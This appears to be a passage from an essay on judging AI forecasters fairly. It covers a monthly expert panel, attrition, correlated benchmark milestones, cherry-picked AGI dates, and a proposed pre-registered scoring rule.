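The group that forecast test scores more accurately was also not necessarily more accurate on the tournament's main subject. Grace and colleagues report that the median AI expert gave a 3 percent probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. An expert might know how quickly models will improve at mathematics without knowing whether people will be able to control them.

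### A panel that answers every month

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy roughly once a month. The institute chose them before anyone knew the answers to its questions, so it can't have selected them for answering those questions correctly. But people who had predicted the progress of the previous few years may have gained a reputation as top experts, which could have made the panel more inclined to expect fast progress than the professions it represents.

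Repeated surveys show when people change their minds. If a panel member moves her date for human-level AI from 2045 to 2032 the month after a breakthrough, she has learned from the breakthrough but did not foresee it. An auditor who looked only at her latest answer might credit her with foresight as well.

A monthly panel also loses members. Those whose forecasts are going badly may be more likely to quit, just as fund managers with poor returns are more likely to close their funds. An auditor should therefore score everyone who joined, including those who answered only the first few surveys.

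### One trend can make many forecasts come true

By late 2026, AI scores had risen on tests of mathematics, academic knowledge and reading, but these gains all depended heavily on steady improvement in the same kind of system. Someone who was right about that improvement, for whatever reason, would have been right about most of the tests, so those correct predictions are not independent evidence of unusual foresight.

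Suppose 1,000 people made forecasts about AI. A hundred of them understood why progress would be fast. The other 900 didn't, but a third of them guessed that it would be. Four hundred people turn out to be right, but only a quarter of them understood why. Asking everyone about ten milestones that all depend on the same trend doesn't separate the two groups, because the same 400 people get all ten right.

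If the milestones were unrelated, and people without understanding had a one in three chance on each, fewer than 1 in 50,000 of them would get all ten right. Nearly everyone with a perfect record would then be one of the hundred who understood. As with many forecasts by one person, the strength of the evidence depends on the number of independent tests, which is small for AI.

The tournament's three test scores show how much dependence between outcomes can matter. If one group gave an outcome a 24.6 percent chance and the other gave it 9.7 percent, and it happens, that favors the first group's view by about 2.5 to 1. Three such outcomes would favor it by about 16 to 1 if they were independent, but still by only 2.5 to 1 if all three depended entirely on one trend. The right figure is probably in between, because the tests cover different skills but the same models take them.

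Forecasts about the order in which AI will gain its abilities depend less on the overall pace of progress. The 2023 respondents expected AI to write best-selling novels long before it solved famous mathematical problems. If someone predicted at the time that AI would solve such a problem before it could wire a new house, another task in the survey, fast progress alone would not have made the prediction true.

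### Deciding now whom to score

People tend to remember the bold forecasts that came true. *2025 in AI predictions* lists forecasts of fast progress, several of which it marks as false. One person expected a model to score 75 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, by the end of the year, but the highest score listed is 37.2 percent. If a model passed 75 percent a year later, the forecaster would look farsighted to anyone who had forgotten the deadline.

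An auditor who tests only one forecaster still has to choose among versions of the forecast. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI advances extremely quickly. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives one of its authors' median dates for AGI over time: 2032 in December 2024, 2031 in April 2025, 2033 in July and 2035 in November. His admirers can later quote whichever estimate was closest, such as the April one if AGI arrives in 2031 or the November one if it arrives in 2035.

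An auditor can prevent this kind of choice by publishing a rule before the outcomes are known. For LEAP, it might say:

- Score everyone who answered the first survey, using the last answer each person gave before January 1, 2027.
- Use only milestones due between 2027 and 2030. People who expect fast progress choose half of them and people who expect slow progress choose the rest.
- Group milestones that depend on the same trend, and give each group the same total weight.
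- Compare everyone with a simple extension of the trend up to the end of 2026.

This rule would still cover a panel member who expected slow progress and quit after three months. It would exclude a blogger who became famous in 2026 for a 2021 prediction, because he wasn't on the panel. To include bloggers, the auditor would have to list them now, along with those whose predictions nobody remembers. The baseline also matters, because by 2027 anyone can see that AI has been improving quickly, and a forecaster shouldn't get much credit for saying that the improvement will continue.

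### How much credit early dates deserve

The best argument for crediting the people who predicted fast progress is that they disagreed with serious rivals. Superforecasters had excellent records on other subjects but gave low probabilities to test scores that models soon reached. Researchers who published at the leading conferences knew the technology well, but in 2022 they expected that machines would not be able to do every task until 2060. By 2023, that estimate had moved 13 years earlier. Anyone who argued for an early date in 2022 and explained why was ahead of most of the field.

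People have predicted early dates for human-level AI since the field began. A forecaster who announced at the start of every decade from 1950 to 2020 that it would arrive within 20 years would have made eight forecasts, and the first six would already have failed. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, the last two will be correct, for a hit rate of 25 percent, but an auditor whose records began in 2010 would see only those two and calculate a hit rate of 100 percent.

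Human-level AI might also take much longer than that. Fast progress on tests and in mathematics makes an early date more plausible but doesn't confirm it, so an auditor who credits the forecast now is grading it before its deadline.

It seems reasonable to give forecasters some credit for specific forecasts that informed people disputed at the time, such as a particular test score by a particular year. A date for human-level AI with no reasons or intermediate predictions deserves very little credit, even if it now looks about right.
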